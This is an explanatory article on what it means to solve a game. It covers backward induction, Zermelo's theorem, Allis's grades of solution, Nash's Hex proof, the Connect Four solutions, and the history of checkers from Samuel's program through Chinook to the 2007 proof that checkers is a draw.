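# What "solved" means for chess, Go and other games

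## What it means to solve a game

A game is solved when somebody has proved what its result will be under perfect play. Tic-tac-toe, for example, always ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake, which anyone can check with pencil and paper. The term comes from the study of two-player games in which both sides see the whole board and luck plays no part, such as chess, checkers and Go. In everyday speech, people tend to use it more loosely, calling a game solved once a machine can beat the best humans at it.

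Solving a game is different from playing it better than any human. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, yet nobody has proved whether chess is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw when both sides play perfectly. Mathematicians have known since 1949 that the first player can always win the board game Hex, but the proof doesn't show how. Jonathan Schaeffer and Robert Lake, computer scientists who worked on checkers, sorted claims that a game is solved into publicly solved (reported as solved), practically solved (better than all humans) and provably solved (mathematically settled). The mathematical sense rests on a few ideas, which a very small game can illustrate.

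### Positions, trees and values

A position is the arrangement on the board and anything else that affects what may happen next, including whose turn it is. The game tree is a diagram of every sequence of moves from a position, with one branch for each legal move, then one for each legal reply, and so on until every path reaches a finished game. The state space is the set of positions that can occur. Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, so the state space is far smaller than the set of possible games. In *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, Allis (1994) counted 5,478 legal positions for tic-tac-toe and estimated its game tree at 9 × 8 × 7 × ... × 1, or 362,880 finished games.

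In one simple game, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of seven, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The game has 14 possible positions and 21 possible sequences of moves from start to finish.

The game-theoretic value of a position is its result (win, loss or draw) when both sides play perfectly. Perfect play is play that always secures at least this value, whatever the opponent does. These definitions refer to each other, but they aren't circular, because the rules fix the value of a finished game. Every other value follows by backward induction, which means working back from the end of the game.

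With no counters left, the player to move has lost, since the opponent has just taken the last one. With one or two left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With three left, the player must leave two or one, and the opponent wins either way, so three is lost. A player can leave three by taking one from four or two from five, so both four and five are won. With six left, the player must leave five or four, which are both won for the opponent, so six is lost. From seven, taking one leaves six, so the player who starts the game wins.

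| Counters left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for the player to move | loss | win | win | loss | win | win | loss | win |
| Winning move | – | take 1 | take 2 | none | take 1 | take 2 | none | take 1 |

Multiples of three are lost for the side to move. Whether that player takes one or two, the opponent can take the other amount, so the two moves together remove exactly three.

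The general rule fits on one line. Write +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, always from the point of view of the player to move. Then, in the form that Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, gives it, the value V of an unfinished position p is

V(p) = the largest value of −V(p after m), over all legal moves m.

The minus sign is needed because each move passes the turn to the opponent, whose gain is the player's loss. The rule assumes that the game has no hidden information or randomness. In games with hidden cards, as Allis notes, perfect play may require choosing moves at random with fixed probabilities, and "solved" then needs a different definition.

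### What Zermelo proved

The same procedure works for any finite game of this kind, so every such game has a value, whether or not anyone knows it. For chess, this result is named after the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published on the question in 1913. The usual statement, repeated in Wikipedia's *Zermelo's theorem (game theory)*, is that exactly one of three things is true: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both players can force at least a draw.

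Zermelo himself took a somewhat different approach, and asked exactly what it means for a position to be won. A position is won for White if White has lines of play that win however Black replies. If White has none but can put off defeat for ever, the position is a draw. If White cannot do even that, Black can force a win. Zermelo also claimed that a forced win never takes more moves than the game has positions. His argument was that in a longer win, some winning position would come up twice, and the winner could have skipped everything in between by playing the second occurrence's move at the first.

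Schwalbe and Walker translated Zermelo's 1913 paper in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* and found that most modern versions of the theorem "bear only a partial relationship to what Zermelo really did". For instance, textbooks often attribute backward induction to the paper, which did not use it. Zermelo's argument about repeated positions also has a gap, because it shortens one line of play at a time, while a forced win has to hold against every defence. Dénes König and László Kalmár later extended and generalised the work, and Kalmár gave the first full proof of the theorem.

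The theorem guarantees that chess has a value but does not show how to find it, and this limitation is important to the meaning of "solved".

### Three grades of solution

Allis, then a doctoral student in the Netherlands, observed in his 1994 thesis that there was no consensus on how much people must know about a game before it counts as solved. He set out three grades of solution. Two of the names came from Paul Colley and one from Donald Michie.

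A game is ultra-weakly solved when somebody has proved the value of the starting position, even if nobody knows a strategy for achieving it. For the seven counters, a proof that the first player wins is an ultra-weak solution.

A weak solution adds a usable strategy that secures the game's value from the starting position. In the counter game, the strategy is to take one counter first and then leave a multiple of three on every later turn. A player who follows it wins every game from the starting position without knowing anything about positions the strategy avoids.

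A strong solution gives the value and a correct move for every legal position. For example, five counters with the opponent to move can only arise if the first player has blundered by taking two at the start. The weak solution never leads to this position, so it doesn't need to include a reply. A strong solution does include one, which is to take two, leave three, and win. (Five counters with the first player to move is a different position, and it does arise in correct play.) This game is so regular that anyone who understands why the weak solution works can write down the strong one at once, but that isn't possible for most board games.

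Tic-tac-toe is a draw, so a player with only a weak solution can always at least draw, but may not know how to win when the opponent makes a mistake. If a game is a win for one side, a program with a weak solution may play the other side with no skill at all. It will still never lose a match in which it plays both sides equally often. Allis thought that guarantee sufficient, and so called a game solved in the thesis if it was at least weakly solved.

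Others have since added grades. Takizawa's "semi-strong" solution covers every position that can arise while at least one player plays perfectly. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (Gévay, 2014) deals with "ultra-strong" solutions, which are also meant to improve the chances of getting more than the game-theoretic value against a fallible opponent. Even a strong solution does not do this, because in a drawn position it treats all drawing moves as equally good, including those that make the opponent's task easy.

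For the weak and strong grades, Allis also required the strategy to work "under reasonable resources". Without this condition, chess would already be solved, because a program that searches the entire game tree before each move is a definite strategy and would play perfectly. But its first move would take far too long to compute. Allis estimated that the chess tree contains about 10<sup>123</sup> finished games. The best shortcut available to an exhaustive search, explained below, would cut this to more than 10<sup>61</sup>, and a machine that examined a billion billion positions every second would still need around 10<sup>36</sup> years.

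As a rough standard, Allis suggested a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes of computing time per move, though he acknowledged that the limit was open to discussion. Whether a game counts as "solved" therefore depends partly on the date, because a program too slow to qualify in one decade can qualify unchanged on the computers of the next.

### Why a weak solution is cheaper

A proof that the first player wins at counters needs only one good move for each position where the first player is to move, but it must cover every move the opponent could make. From seven counters, the proof therefore includes only "take one". At six, it covers both of the opponent's replies, and after each it needs only the move that leaves three. At three, it again covers both replies, and the first player takes whatever remains. The proof therefore covers 2 × 2 = 4 of the 21 games and 8 of the 14 positions.

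More generally, suppose every position offers b moves and every game lasts d moves. The full tree then contains b<sup>d</sup> finished games. A proof for one side branches only on the opponent's turns, which are half the total, so it contains about b<sup>d/2</sup> finished games, the square root of the number in the full tree. With ten moves per position and ten moves per game, that is 100,000 games instead of ten billion. Proving a draw takes two such proofs, one for each side to show that it can avoid losing, which roughly doubles the work.

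The square root is a best case because it assumes that the search tries a good move first whenever one good move is enough. A program that could always do this would already have nearly solved the game. Allis took the estimate from 1975 work by Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore on alpha-beta search, the standard method for searching game trees, which abandons a branch as soon as it can no longer affect the result.

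Allis's solution of go-moku shows how much smaller a finished proof can be than the search for it. Go-moku is five-in-a-row on a 15-by-15 board, and the first player can force a win. Under free-style rules, the final solution tree had 138,790 stored positions. Only about one in forty of the positions that the main search created ended up in the solution.

A proof of this kind also depends on its software being correct. The go-moku program ran to almost 20,000 lines, about half of them for the user interface, and the calculation used 11 workstations in parallel, some of which crashed at inconvenient times. Allis therefore wrote a separate checking module that applied the definition directly. For each position with the first player to move, it looked for a stored successor; for each move by the opponent, it looked for either a stored successor or a forced win. The module found gaps in the database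 and a programming error, and after repairs both versions of the game passed. It still relied on the original program's component for finding forced wins, so the check was not fully independent.

### Hex: a winner without a strategy

Hex uses a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, often 11 by 11. Two players, say Red and Blue, take turns placing a stone of their own colour on an empty cell. Stones never move or leave the board. Red tries to join the left side to the right with an unbroken chain of red stones, and Blue tries to join the top to the bottom with blue ones. The game dates from 1942, and John Nash proved that the first player can force a win. *Two-Player Perfect Information Games* (Hsu, 2024), a set of university lecture slides, explains the proof in detail.

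The proof first needs the fact that Hex cannot end in a draw. Suppose the board is full, and mark every red stone that touches the right side or connects to it through other red stones. If the marked region reaches the left side, Red has won. Otherwise, blue stones block it, forming a wall along its edge from the top of the board to the bottom. The wall has no gaps, because any red stone touching the region would be part of it. The wall's stones also touch one another, because only three cells meet at any corner of a hexagonal grid, so two blue stones cannot sit diagonally across a corner with red connecting between them. The wall is therefore a connected chain from top to bottom, and Blue has won.

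This argument fails on a board of squares, where four cells meet at each corner. Hex also cannot have two winners, because a chain from left to right separates the top from the bottom.

Because the game must end and cannot be a draw, backward induction shows that either the first or the second player has a winning strategy. Nash's strategy-stealing argument shows that the second player cannot have one.

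1. Suppose that the second player has a winning strategy.
2. The first player places a stone on any cell, and from then on pretends that it is not there. She now appears to be the one who moves second.
3. She answers each of her opponent's moves with the winning strategy, swapping the colours and flipping the board, since the two players are joining different sides.
4. If the strategy at some point requires the cell where her ignored stone already stands, she places a stone on any other cell and ignores that one instead.
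5. The extra stone cannot hurt her. In Hex a stone of one's own can only lengthen one's chains and deny a cell to the opponent.
6. So the first player wins too. Both players cannot win the same game, and the supposition in step 1 must be false.

The proof does not establish that every opening move wins, and it does not identify one that does, because the instruction to place a stone "on any cell" is part of an assumption that turns out to be false. The proof also applies only to the empty board, and only to games in which an extra move never does any harm. The counter game does not meet this condition, since a player facing six counters would rather pass.

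A common variant shows the same gap between knowing who wins and knowing how. To offset the advantage of moving first, one player places the opening stone and the other then chooses which colour to play. This version is a win for the player who chooses, because any opening stone leaves a position that is won for one colour or the other, and the chooser can take the winning colour. This proof is complete, but it doesn't show which colour wins after a given opening.

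Computers have found actual strategies slowly, one board size at a time. Hsu lists solutions for 6 by 6 in 1994, 7 by 7 in 2001, 8 by 8 in 2009 and 9 by 9 in 2013, followed by a solution for only the most central opening on the 10 by 10 board. Nash had shown decades earlier which player wins on all of these boards and on every larger one.

### Connect Four: from weak to strong

In Connect Four, two players drop discs into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows, where each disc falls to the lowest free cell. The first to line up four discs wins. Two people solved the game within weeks of each other in 1988, and the University of Alberta's *Solved Games* page lists their solutions as independent. James Allen's brute-force search took about 300 hours of computing time and established that the first player can force a win after opening in the centre. Analysing that one opening was enough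 because the winning side needs only one good move.

Allis's solution, in October of that year, relied on knowledge of the game. His program, Victor, applied nine strategic rules about threats to evaluate many positions without playing them out. It first took about 350 hours, then less than 25 on comparable hardware after Allis added another rule and changed the search method. Victor could also show why a position was won, which a brute-force search cannot do.

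Both results were weak solutions. To solve the game strongly, John Tromp calculated the value of every position eight moves into the game (counting each player's moves separately), which took some 40,000 hours of computing. An ordinary search can quickly find the value of any later position. Whether this made Connect Four strongly solved depends on the resources clause. Allis wrote in 1994 that Victor, combined with Tromp's database, could evaluate almost any position within minutes, which is about the limit the thesis had set. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, says that Tromp's work "effectively" solved the game strongly.

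Böck, a computer scientist at TU Wien in Vienna, solved Connect Four with a table that holds the result of each of its 4,531,985,219,092 positions. In 1994 Allis had put the limit for complete enumeration at roughly 10<sup>11</sup> positions, about a fortieth of this number.

The calculation used binary decision diagrams, which are charts of yes-or-no questions about the board. Each diagram merges identical parts, so it can represent a huge set of positions, and a program can process the whole set without listing its members. Böck's program first worked forward from the empty board and built one set for each number of discs, from 0 to 42. Then it worked backward from the full boards. A position is won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, drawn if no move does that but some move leads to a draw, and lost otherwise. This is the procedure from the seven counters, applied to billions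 of positions at a time. Gévay, who works on nine men's morris, calls this kind of backward calculation retrograde analysis and describes it as the standard way to solve a game strongly.

Researchers had already tried decision diagrams on Connect Four and proved that, with a natural description of the board, the diagrams grow exponentially with the size of the board. A 2014 estimate was that a method combining diagrams with conventional search would take 93 days on a machine with 192 GB of memory. Böck used a more compact description of the board. Instead of two yes-or-no variables per cell, it has one per cell and a spare row. The whole calculation took 47 hours on one core of a desktop processor with 128 GB of memory. The table occupies 89.6 GB, or about a sixth of a bit per position.

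The table records wins, draws and losses but not how long they take, so Böck added a search that finds the quickest win. With perfect play by both sides, the first player wins by opening in the centre and completes the line with the 41st of the 42 discs. Of the other six openings, two lead to a draw and four to a loss.

Now that the full solution is available, researchers can measure how much less computation a weak solution needs. Takizawa used the known values to make a search always try the best move first, and counted the positions it visited in proving that the first player wins. The early counts match the pattern of the proof exactly.

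| Discs on the board | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions in the weak solution | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 47 | 47 | 96,450,672 |
| Positions in the strong solution | 1 | 7 | 49 | 238 | 1,120 | 4,263 | 4,531,985,219,092 |

The proof covers one opening move, all seven replies, and one answer to each reply. The opponent's next moves lead to 47 positions, two fewer than 7 × 7, because some lines of play reach the same position. Over the whole game, the strong solution covers about 47,000 times as many positions as the weak one. This ratio somewhat overstates the advantage of a weak solution, because someone solving the game for the first time would not have the answers used to sort the moves.

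### The forecasts of 1991

In 1990 Allis, Jaap van den Herik and Bob Herschberg predicted how well computers would play fifteen games in 2000, and they published the forecasts in 1991. The games were those of the Computer Olympiads, tournaments for game-playing programs. Hsu's slides define "grand master" as beating most human players, "world champion" as equal to the best human, and "over champion" as definitely better than the best human. "Solved" ranked above all three on the five-level scale.

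Allis reprinted the table in the thesis. The version in Hsu's slides is the same except that it adds 9×9 Go, at grand-master level. The table below follows the thesis.

| Forecast for 2000 | Games | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | Connect Four, qubic, nine men's morris, go-moku, awari | All solved by 1994 except awari, solved in 2002 |
| Over champion | checkers, Othello, Scrabble, backgammon, renju | Reached in checkers, Othello and Scrabble; backgammon at least level with the best humans; renju unclear |
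| World champion | chess, draughts (10 by 10) | Reached in chess in 1997; draughts close to this level in 1994 |
| Grand master | Chinese chess, bridge | Bridge still at amateur level in 1994; Hsu dates professional strength in Chinese chess to 2007 |
| Amateur | Go | Correct |

Nine of the fifteen forecasts clearly came true, though two of those were for games that had already been solved. Allis and his colleagues knew in 1990 that Connect Four was solved, but not that Oren Patashnik had solved qubic, a three-dimensional tic-tac-toe on a 4 by 4 by 4 grid, ten years earlier. The only clear miss in the top row is awari, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds, for which the forecast was off by two years.

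The evidence for how well programs played around 2000 is thinner than the evidence for the proofs. According to the bookseller World of Books' summary of *Chips Challenging Champions*, a book on the subject, computers were ahead of humans at checkers, Othello and Scrabble after the progress of the 1990s, and "at least as good as the best humans" at backgammon and chess. For backgammon, this is a slightly weaker claim than "definitely better". Reports from the time also need some care. Science News (1997) described the programs for seven games that met at a conference that year as all playing at or near championship level. One of those games was Go, but Allis had rated the best Go programs as equal to weak club players three years earlier, and Hsu's slides still put them at amateur level in 2008.

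Renju is hard to classify because the name covers more than one game. It is go-moku with certain moves forbidden to the first player, and professionals add opening rules to make the game fairer. Allis wrote in 1994 that the classification of renju was a compromise, because renju without the opening rules belonged under "solved" and the professional game only at grand-master level. Hsu credits János Wágner and István Virág with weakly solving renju in 2000, showing that the first player can force a win.

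*Games solved* (Hsu, 2013) includes a second round of forecasts, made in 2000 for 2010, which moved checkers and Othello up to "solved". Checkers was solved in 2007, but Othello was not solved until 2023.

The order of the columns reflects Allis's view that solving a game meant perfection and that outwitting human beings was "the simpler task". Several games on the list support this. Awari programs were already stronger than the best humans in 1994, eight years before the game was solved, and programs also surpassed the human champions at checkers and Othello before those games were solved. But the scale does not consistently rank playing strength. An ultra-weak solution such as Nash's provides no strategy. A program with a weak solution is unbeatable when it plays the side proven to win, but it may play the other side poorly, and a program that has only learned to play better than any human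 would be much harder to beat from that side.

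## Checkers: called solved in 1962, 1994 and 2007

In checkers, called draughts in Britain, two players have twelve pieces each on the 32 dark squares of an eight-by-eight board. Ordinary pieces, called men, move one square diagonally forward. A man that reaches the far side becomes a king and may also move backward. Players capture by jumping over an enemy piece, and must capture when they can. A player who has no pieces left or cannot move loses.

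People have called checkers solved because of a single game in 1962, a world title in 1994 and a computer proof in 2007. In *Solving the Game of Checkers*, written when the proof was still a plan, Schaeffer and Lake (1996) distinguished three senses of "solved". They considered checkers publicly solved by the 1962 game, because the media gave that impression, and practically solved by their own program, because it played better than all humans. They thought a provable solution was close.

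### Samuel's program and Robert Nealey

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, began writing a checkers program in the early 1950s and kept returning to it for more than two decades. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* credits Samuel with coining the term "machine learning" for the way the program improved with practice. The program looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it reached by adding up weighted features, such as the number of squares a player could move to. It adjusted the weights as it played, and stored the positions it met with their scores so that later searches could reuse them.

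In 1961 the editors of an early collection of AI research asked Samuel for a paper that would include the program's best game. Samuel decided to try the program against a strong player and chose Robert Nealey (also spelled Nealy), a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut, though it is no longer clear why. The program won. IBM's *Research News* described Nealey as a former state champion and one of the best players in the country.

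Neither description was accurate. Nealey first won the Connecticut title in 1966, four years after the game, and no recognised master had ever won it, according to *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, a University of Alberta web page that reprints part of a 1997 book by Schaeffer. Nealey claimed to be a master, but Schaeffer and Lake put his highest rank one class below that.

The play was also weaker than its reputation. Schaeffer later analysed the game with Chinook, a much stronger program his team wrote at the University of Alberta. Chinook rated the game as level until White's 16th move, when Nealey moved the last man guarding his back row and gave Samuel's program a free king. A search of eleven plies (a ply is one move by one player) is enough to show that this loses. Samuel's program weakened its own back row on its 25th move, but Nealey missed the resulting chance to draw. Samuel called that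 move a master stroke in his notes, and Nealey wrote afterwards that the machine had "played a perfect ending without one misstep".

Nealey and the program played a six-game rematch by post the following year, which took more than five months. Nealey won one game and drew five. Schaeffer and Lake call this a decisive victory, which overstates a margin of one game. They also report that in 1965 the program played four games each against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were then contesting the world championship, and lost all eight.

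The Alberta page dates these games to 1966, but Samuel (1967), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, says that Hellman won four games by mail in 1965 and drew one hurried game across the board. Samuel also writes that the program had not managed to outplay the best human players, and that the Pacific Coast champion had recently beaten current versions of it twice.

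### How the label spread

The popular press did not share Samuel's caution, as later claims collected on the Alberta page show. Thomas Hoover wrote in *Omni* magazine in 1979 that computers had become unbeatable at checkers several years earlier, which overstated their playing strength. Lynn Steen wrote in *Science News* in 1975 that computers could deal with checkers "by looking all the way to the end of the game". Doing so would solve checkers in the mathematical sense, but no computer of the time could do it.

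The strongest program of the 1970s came from Duke University. In 1977 it lost a friendly match to a grandmaster, Elbert Lowder, with one win, two losses and two draws. The Duke team accepted a $5,000 challenge match against the world champion but then decided not to play.

Checkers evidently lost some funding and interest because people thought it was solved. In 1992 Schaeffer asked a member of Canada's main science funding agency why it had turned down a proposal for research on checkers, and the reply began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" Schaeffer and Lake hold that, because of the one win against Nealey, all the artificial intelligence research that might have used checkers switched to chess. "All" is too strong, since the Duke team did work on checkers. Chess had also attracted programmers before the Nealey game (Samuel's paper cites a 1958 article on chess programs).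 It is hard to say how much of the work on chess would otherwise have gone to checkers.

### What Bellman predicted

Schaeffer and Lake give another example of the loose usage, a 1965 article in which "Richard Bellin" predicted that "within ten years, checkers will be a completely decidable game". The author was actually Richard Bellman, a RAND Corporation mathematician who had developed dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving its parts in order and storing the answers. The Alberta page gives his name correctly but lists the prediction among samples of "nonsense" that followed Samuel's win.

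Bellman's article, which Haworth (2020) reprints with *Thomas Ströhlein's Endgame Tables*, does not support that reading. It starts with chess and defines the value of every position by backward induction, treating White's move and Black's reply as a single step.

He called this rule useless for computing as it stood, because chess has too many positions, and proposed dividing them into layers. A player can undo a king's move by moving the king back, but can't undo a capture or a pawn's advance. Positions connected by reversible moves belong to the same layer, and an irreversible move leads to another layer with no way back. A computer can therefore work out the results for the last layers first, store them and use them to work out the earlier layers. In chess endings with only kings and pawns, a layer contains at most 64 × 64 = 4,096 positions, which the computers of 1964 could handle.

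For checkers, Bellman suggested forming the layers mainly by the number of men left. As a shortcut, he proposed stopping as soon as five or more kings were on the board and assuming that the result was then obvious. He admitted that this assumption was false for specially composed problems, though it seemed true in actual play, and he expected bigger computers to make the shortcut unnecessary.

Bellman therefore meant a true solution, with the value and best move worked out by calculation. He mentions Samuel's program only as the most successful so far and never suggests that it had solved the game. Schaeffer and Lake were wrong to treat the article as an example of the loose use of "solved".

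It was still a bad forecast, because the weak solution came 32 years after Bellman's deadline and nobody has yet produced a strong solution, which is the more natural reading of "completely decidable". RAND's abstract of Bellman (1964), *On the Application of Dynamic Programming to the Determination of Optimal Play*, makes a weaker claim, that the method would "in all probability" work for the whole of checkers. Neither the abstract nor the article estimates the number of positions in checkers, which turned out to be the main obstacle.

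### Chinook and Marion Tinsley

Schaeffer had written a strong chess program in the 1980s, but IBM was about to put far greater resources into Deep Blue. He turned to checkers in 1989 and "naively thought" he could solve it, he told Scientific American in *Computers Solve Checkers*. This soon proved impossible with 16 megabytes of memory, so he tried to beat the world champion instead.

The champion was Marion Tinsley, a professor of mathematics and Baptist minister in Florida. *Marion Tinsley* (Schaeffer, 1996) reports that he lost seven games in the last 45 years of his life, two of them to Chinook. Most human opponents played him only for a draw, and he had once retired for twelve years for lack of competition. Chinook played risky moves, and Tinsley said playing it made him feel like a young man again.

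In 1990 Chinook finished second to Tinsley in the US championship without losing a game, which earned it the right to challenge for the world title. The American and English federations refused to sanction the match, saying the title was for humans. Tinsley resigned as champion and signed a contract to play anyway. The federations then created a separate man-machine championship. In London in 1992 Tinsley won four games to two, with 33 draws. One of Chinook's four losses was a forfeit after a computer failure. Another came near the end, when Chinook needed a win and Schaeffer set it to play aggressively.

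The rematch in 1994 began with six draws. Tinsley was in pain and could not sleep. According to *How Checkers Was Solved*, Schaeffer took him to hospital, where he was given only an antacid. An X-ray the next day showed a lump on his pancreas. Tinsley withdrew, and Chinook became the first program to win a world championship in a serious game of skill. Tinsley died the following April. Chinook defended the title twice against Don Lafferty, another grandmaster.

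Schaeffer and Lake admit that this was not a satisfactory way to win a championship. Their case for calling checkers solved in practice rests on a longer record. In its last 242 games, more than 220 of them against grandmasters, Chinook had lost once and had drawn one other game from a lost position. They list four sources of its strength:

- a search that looked at least 19 plies ahead on average under tournament conditions, and often 30 or more in important lines
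- a scoring formula with 25 weighted features, which the team developed with a checkers expert
- stored values for all positions with eight or fewer pieces
- a library of 60,000 opening positions, which the team had checked by computer, correcting hundreds of errors in the published literature

In each of the program's rare losses, the opponent left the opening library early and reached a position whose consequences lay more than about 25 plies ahead. Schaeffer and Lake expected such losses to become even rarer as the program improved. They sometimes say that checkers can already "be regarded" as solved in practice and sometimes that it will be.

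Chinook's 1994 title is a convenient date for the practical solution of checkers, but the evidence is firmer for 1996. In its two title matches against Tinsley, Chinook won two games over the board, lost three and drew the rest, not counting a forfeit. Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, acknowledge that the unfinished rematch left open who was the better player. They say only that Chinook was much stronger than all human players by 1996, by which time Tinsley had died.

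An earlier game, from a 1990 exhibition match, shows why winning a title and proving a result are different tasks. When Schaeffer played Chinook's tenth move on the board, Tinsley immediately said, "You're going to regret that". Chinook was searching about twenty moves ahead and evaluated its own position as better, but it resigned on move 36. Schaeffer estimated that it would have needed to search sixty moves ahead to see that the tenth move lost.

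By 1996 his team could prove that Tinsley was right. They showed that the final position was lost, stored the result, and worked back one move at a time, so that each search could use the earlier results. The proof also showed that a different tenth move would have drawn. They planned to use much the same method on the whole of checkers.

### How many positions

Checkers has 500,995,484,682,338,672,639 positions, or about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup>, counting every combination of up to twelve pieces a side. With only one piece on the board there are 120, because a man of either colour can stand on 28 squares (it becomes a king on the last row) and a king of either colour can stand on all 32.

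Many of these positions can never occur. For example, no legal game leads to a position with 24 pieces on the board, ten of them kings, because compulsory captures would have removed some of the pieces first. Schaeffer and Lake also set aside positions that sensible play would not reach, such as most of those in which one side is three or more pieces ahead, which left slightly under 10<sup>18</sup>. A computer that settled a million of these a second would still need about 30,000 years.

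A weak solution needs far fewer positions, since it covers only one good move wherever one is enough. Schaeffer and Lake thought a proof might contain as few as 10<sup>9</sup> positions in the best case. It was hard to know which positions a proof would need, and the team worked on this from both the start and the end of the game.

### Working back from finished games

Retrograde analysis starts with positions whose outcomes follow directly from the rules. The program lists every position with one piece, each a win for the side with that piece, and then every position with two.

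The program values the two-piece positions by backward induction, but one two-piece position can lead to another whose value is still unknown. Each value it finds may settle other positions, so it goes through the list repeatedly until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws, because neither side can force a win and the kings can move back and forth forever. The program then does the same for three pieces, then four, and so on. A capture always leads to a table that is already complete. These tables are Bellman's layers, divided by the number of pieces on the board.

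The work grew quickly with each added piece.

| Pieces on the board | Positions with up to that many pieces | When the team finished the table |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 7 million | 1989 |
| 8 | 443,748,401,247 | 1996 |
| 10 | 39,271,258,813,439 | 2005 |

The tables up to eight pieces had taken seven years. The full game could not yet be solved, and the team stopped work. When it resumed in 2001, it recomputed the same tables in one month. The finished ten-piece tables fit into 237 gigabytes, with about 154 positions in each byte, and a program can look up a value without unpacking the rest. They record whether a position is won, lost or drawn, but not how long a win takes. Another researcher found a position in them that takes 279 plies to win, which suggests how risky Bellman's shortcut of judging endings by eye would have been.

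Positions with ten pieces or fewer make up only about one in 13 million of all checkers positions. They are so useful because captures are compulsory, which tends to clear the board quickly. A search from the opening can often reach one of these positions and stop there.

### Searching forward from the start

The forward search used two standard methods.

Alpha-beta search keeps track of the result each side can already be sure of and drops any line that cannot improve on it. Suppose White has found a move that draws and is examining another. If one Black reply to the second move wins for Black, the program can abandon that move without looking at the remaining replies. Samuel calculated that, without alpha-beta, looking ten plies ahead with eight moves in each position would involve about a billion positions and take his computer over 1,000 hours. With alpha-beta and the moves in the ideal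 order, it would involve about 66,000 positions and take five minutes.

Proof-number search instead tries to settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether White can win, by exploring first where the answer looks easiest to prove. Suppose White can play move A, which allows Black four replies, or move B, which allows only one. Proving that A wins means proving four positions, while B requires only one, so White's position gets a proof number of one and the program tries B first. A position's proof number is the smallest of those below it when White is to move, because one winning move is enough, and their sum when Black is to move, because White must have an answer to every reply. The program keeps a matching count for proving that the answer is no.

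In early trials on checkers, alpha-beta usually did much better than proof-number search, but occasionally proof-number search won by an enormous margin. Proof-number search works best when some moves leave the opponent far fewer replies than others. Apart from captures, the number of replies in checkers does not vary much, and the search sometimes followed a line to great depth while missing a simpler solution.

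The 2007 proof combined the two. A program called the manager kept the master copy of the proof and used proof-number search to choose which positions to examine next, typically several hundred at a time. It sent them to other computers, where Chinook first ran an alpha-beta search of 17 to 23 plies, with a target of 15 seconds. If that proved nothing, a version of proof-number search that needs less memory ran for another 100 seconds. The result could be a definite value, a limit such as "at least a draw", or only Chinook's estimate.

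The manager also used the estimates to plan the work. At first it counted any position that Chinook scored as clearly better for one side as a win for that side, and completed the proof on this assumption. It then raised the required score, repairing the proof wherever it no longer held, until only real wins counted. This gave an outline of the proof early, and the computers spent most of their time filling it in. The team also gave the manager one line of best play from the human literature to start from, which saved time but was not essential to the proof.

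### Nineteen openings

The top of the finished proof is small enough to follow by hand. Players number the dark squares from 1 to 32, and Black, who moves first, has seven possible opening moves.

| Black's first move | White's replies in the proof | Black's next moves in the proof | Openings | Result for Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–13 | all seven | one for each reply | 7 | draw |
| 9–14 | 23–18 | a forced capture | 1 | draw at best |
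| 10–14 | 23–18 | a forced capture | 1 | draw at best |
| 10–15 | 22–18 | a forced capture | 1 | draw at best |
| 11–15 | 22–18 | a forced capture | 1 | draw at best |
| 11–16 | 23–19 | a forced capture | 1 | draw at best |
| 12–16 | 24–19 | all seven | 7 | draw at best |

The 9–13 row shows that Black can avoid losing. Proving that White can too requires one good reply to each of Black's seven moves. White's reply to 9–13 is 22–17, which forces a capture and leads to a draw.

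The forced captures keep the table short, because in five of the rows White's reply leaves Black only one legal move. In the last row, White answers 12–16 with 24–19, and the team had to prove seven openings. Answering with 23–19 would have forced a capture and left only one opening to prove, but human experts thought that opening won for Black, and the program's preliminary analysis pointed to the same result.

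The manager sent out about 15 million positions, the deepest of them 154 plies from the start, though in hindsight 3.3 million would have been enough. Searching each one meant examining roughly ten million more, so the forward search covered around 10<sup>14</sup> positions. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, tables alone would have needed 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> entries to cover the entire game, and alpha-beta search alone would have had to examine about 10<sup>21</sup> positions, on very optimistic assumptions.

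The team used more than 200 processors to compute the tables at the peak in 1992, and an average of 50 computers ran during the final year. The 18 years usually given for the project include a break from 1997 to 2001. The team announced in April 2007 that checkers is a draw and published the result in *Science* that July. Checkers was the most complex popular game that anyone had solved, with about a million times as many positions as Connect Four.

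The stored proof contains only the top ten million positions, approximately. A complete proof, with every line continued to the ten-piece tables, would have taken many tens of terabytes, more storage than the team had. When a user follows a line past the stored part, the program repeats the search, which takes about two minutes. Under Allis's rule that a strategy must work with reasonable resources, this counts as a weak solution.

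### Whether the proof is right

The proof is too large for anyone to check by reading it. Schaeffer and colleagues expected some scepticism, and recalled that some mathematicians had distrusted the 1976 computer proof that four colours are enough for any map. They checked the calculations for consistency, and some of the computations were verified independently. They also compared the main lines with published human analysis, and the only mistakes they found were in the human analysis.

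"Checkers Is Solved" argues that an error in the computation would probably not change the result. A wrong value 40 plies from the start would have to survive 40 rounds of choosing between moves to do so, and the paper calls the chance of this vanishingly small. The argument works well for isolated faults, such as a corrupted file, but is weaker for a programming mistake that produces the same error in many places. Repeated positions are one likely source of such mistakes, because whether a position is a draw by repetition can depend on how the players reached it, and ordinary search programs sometimes get this wrong. The team developed a new algorithm to handle this.

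Jaap van den Herik, a computer scientist at Maastricht University who had seen the details, told Scientific American that the result was "close to 100 percent" certain. The result also matched what grandmasters had believed for decades.

### What a perfect draw leaves out

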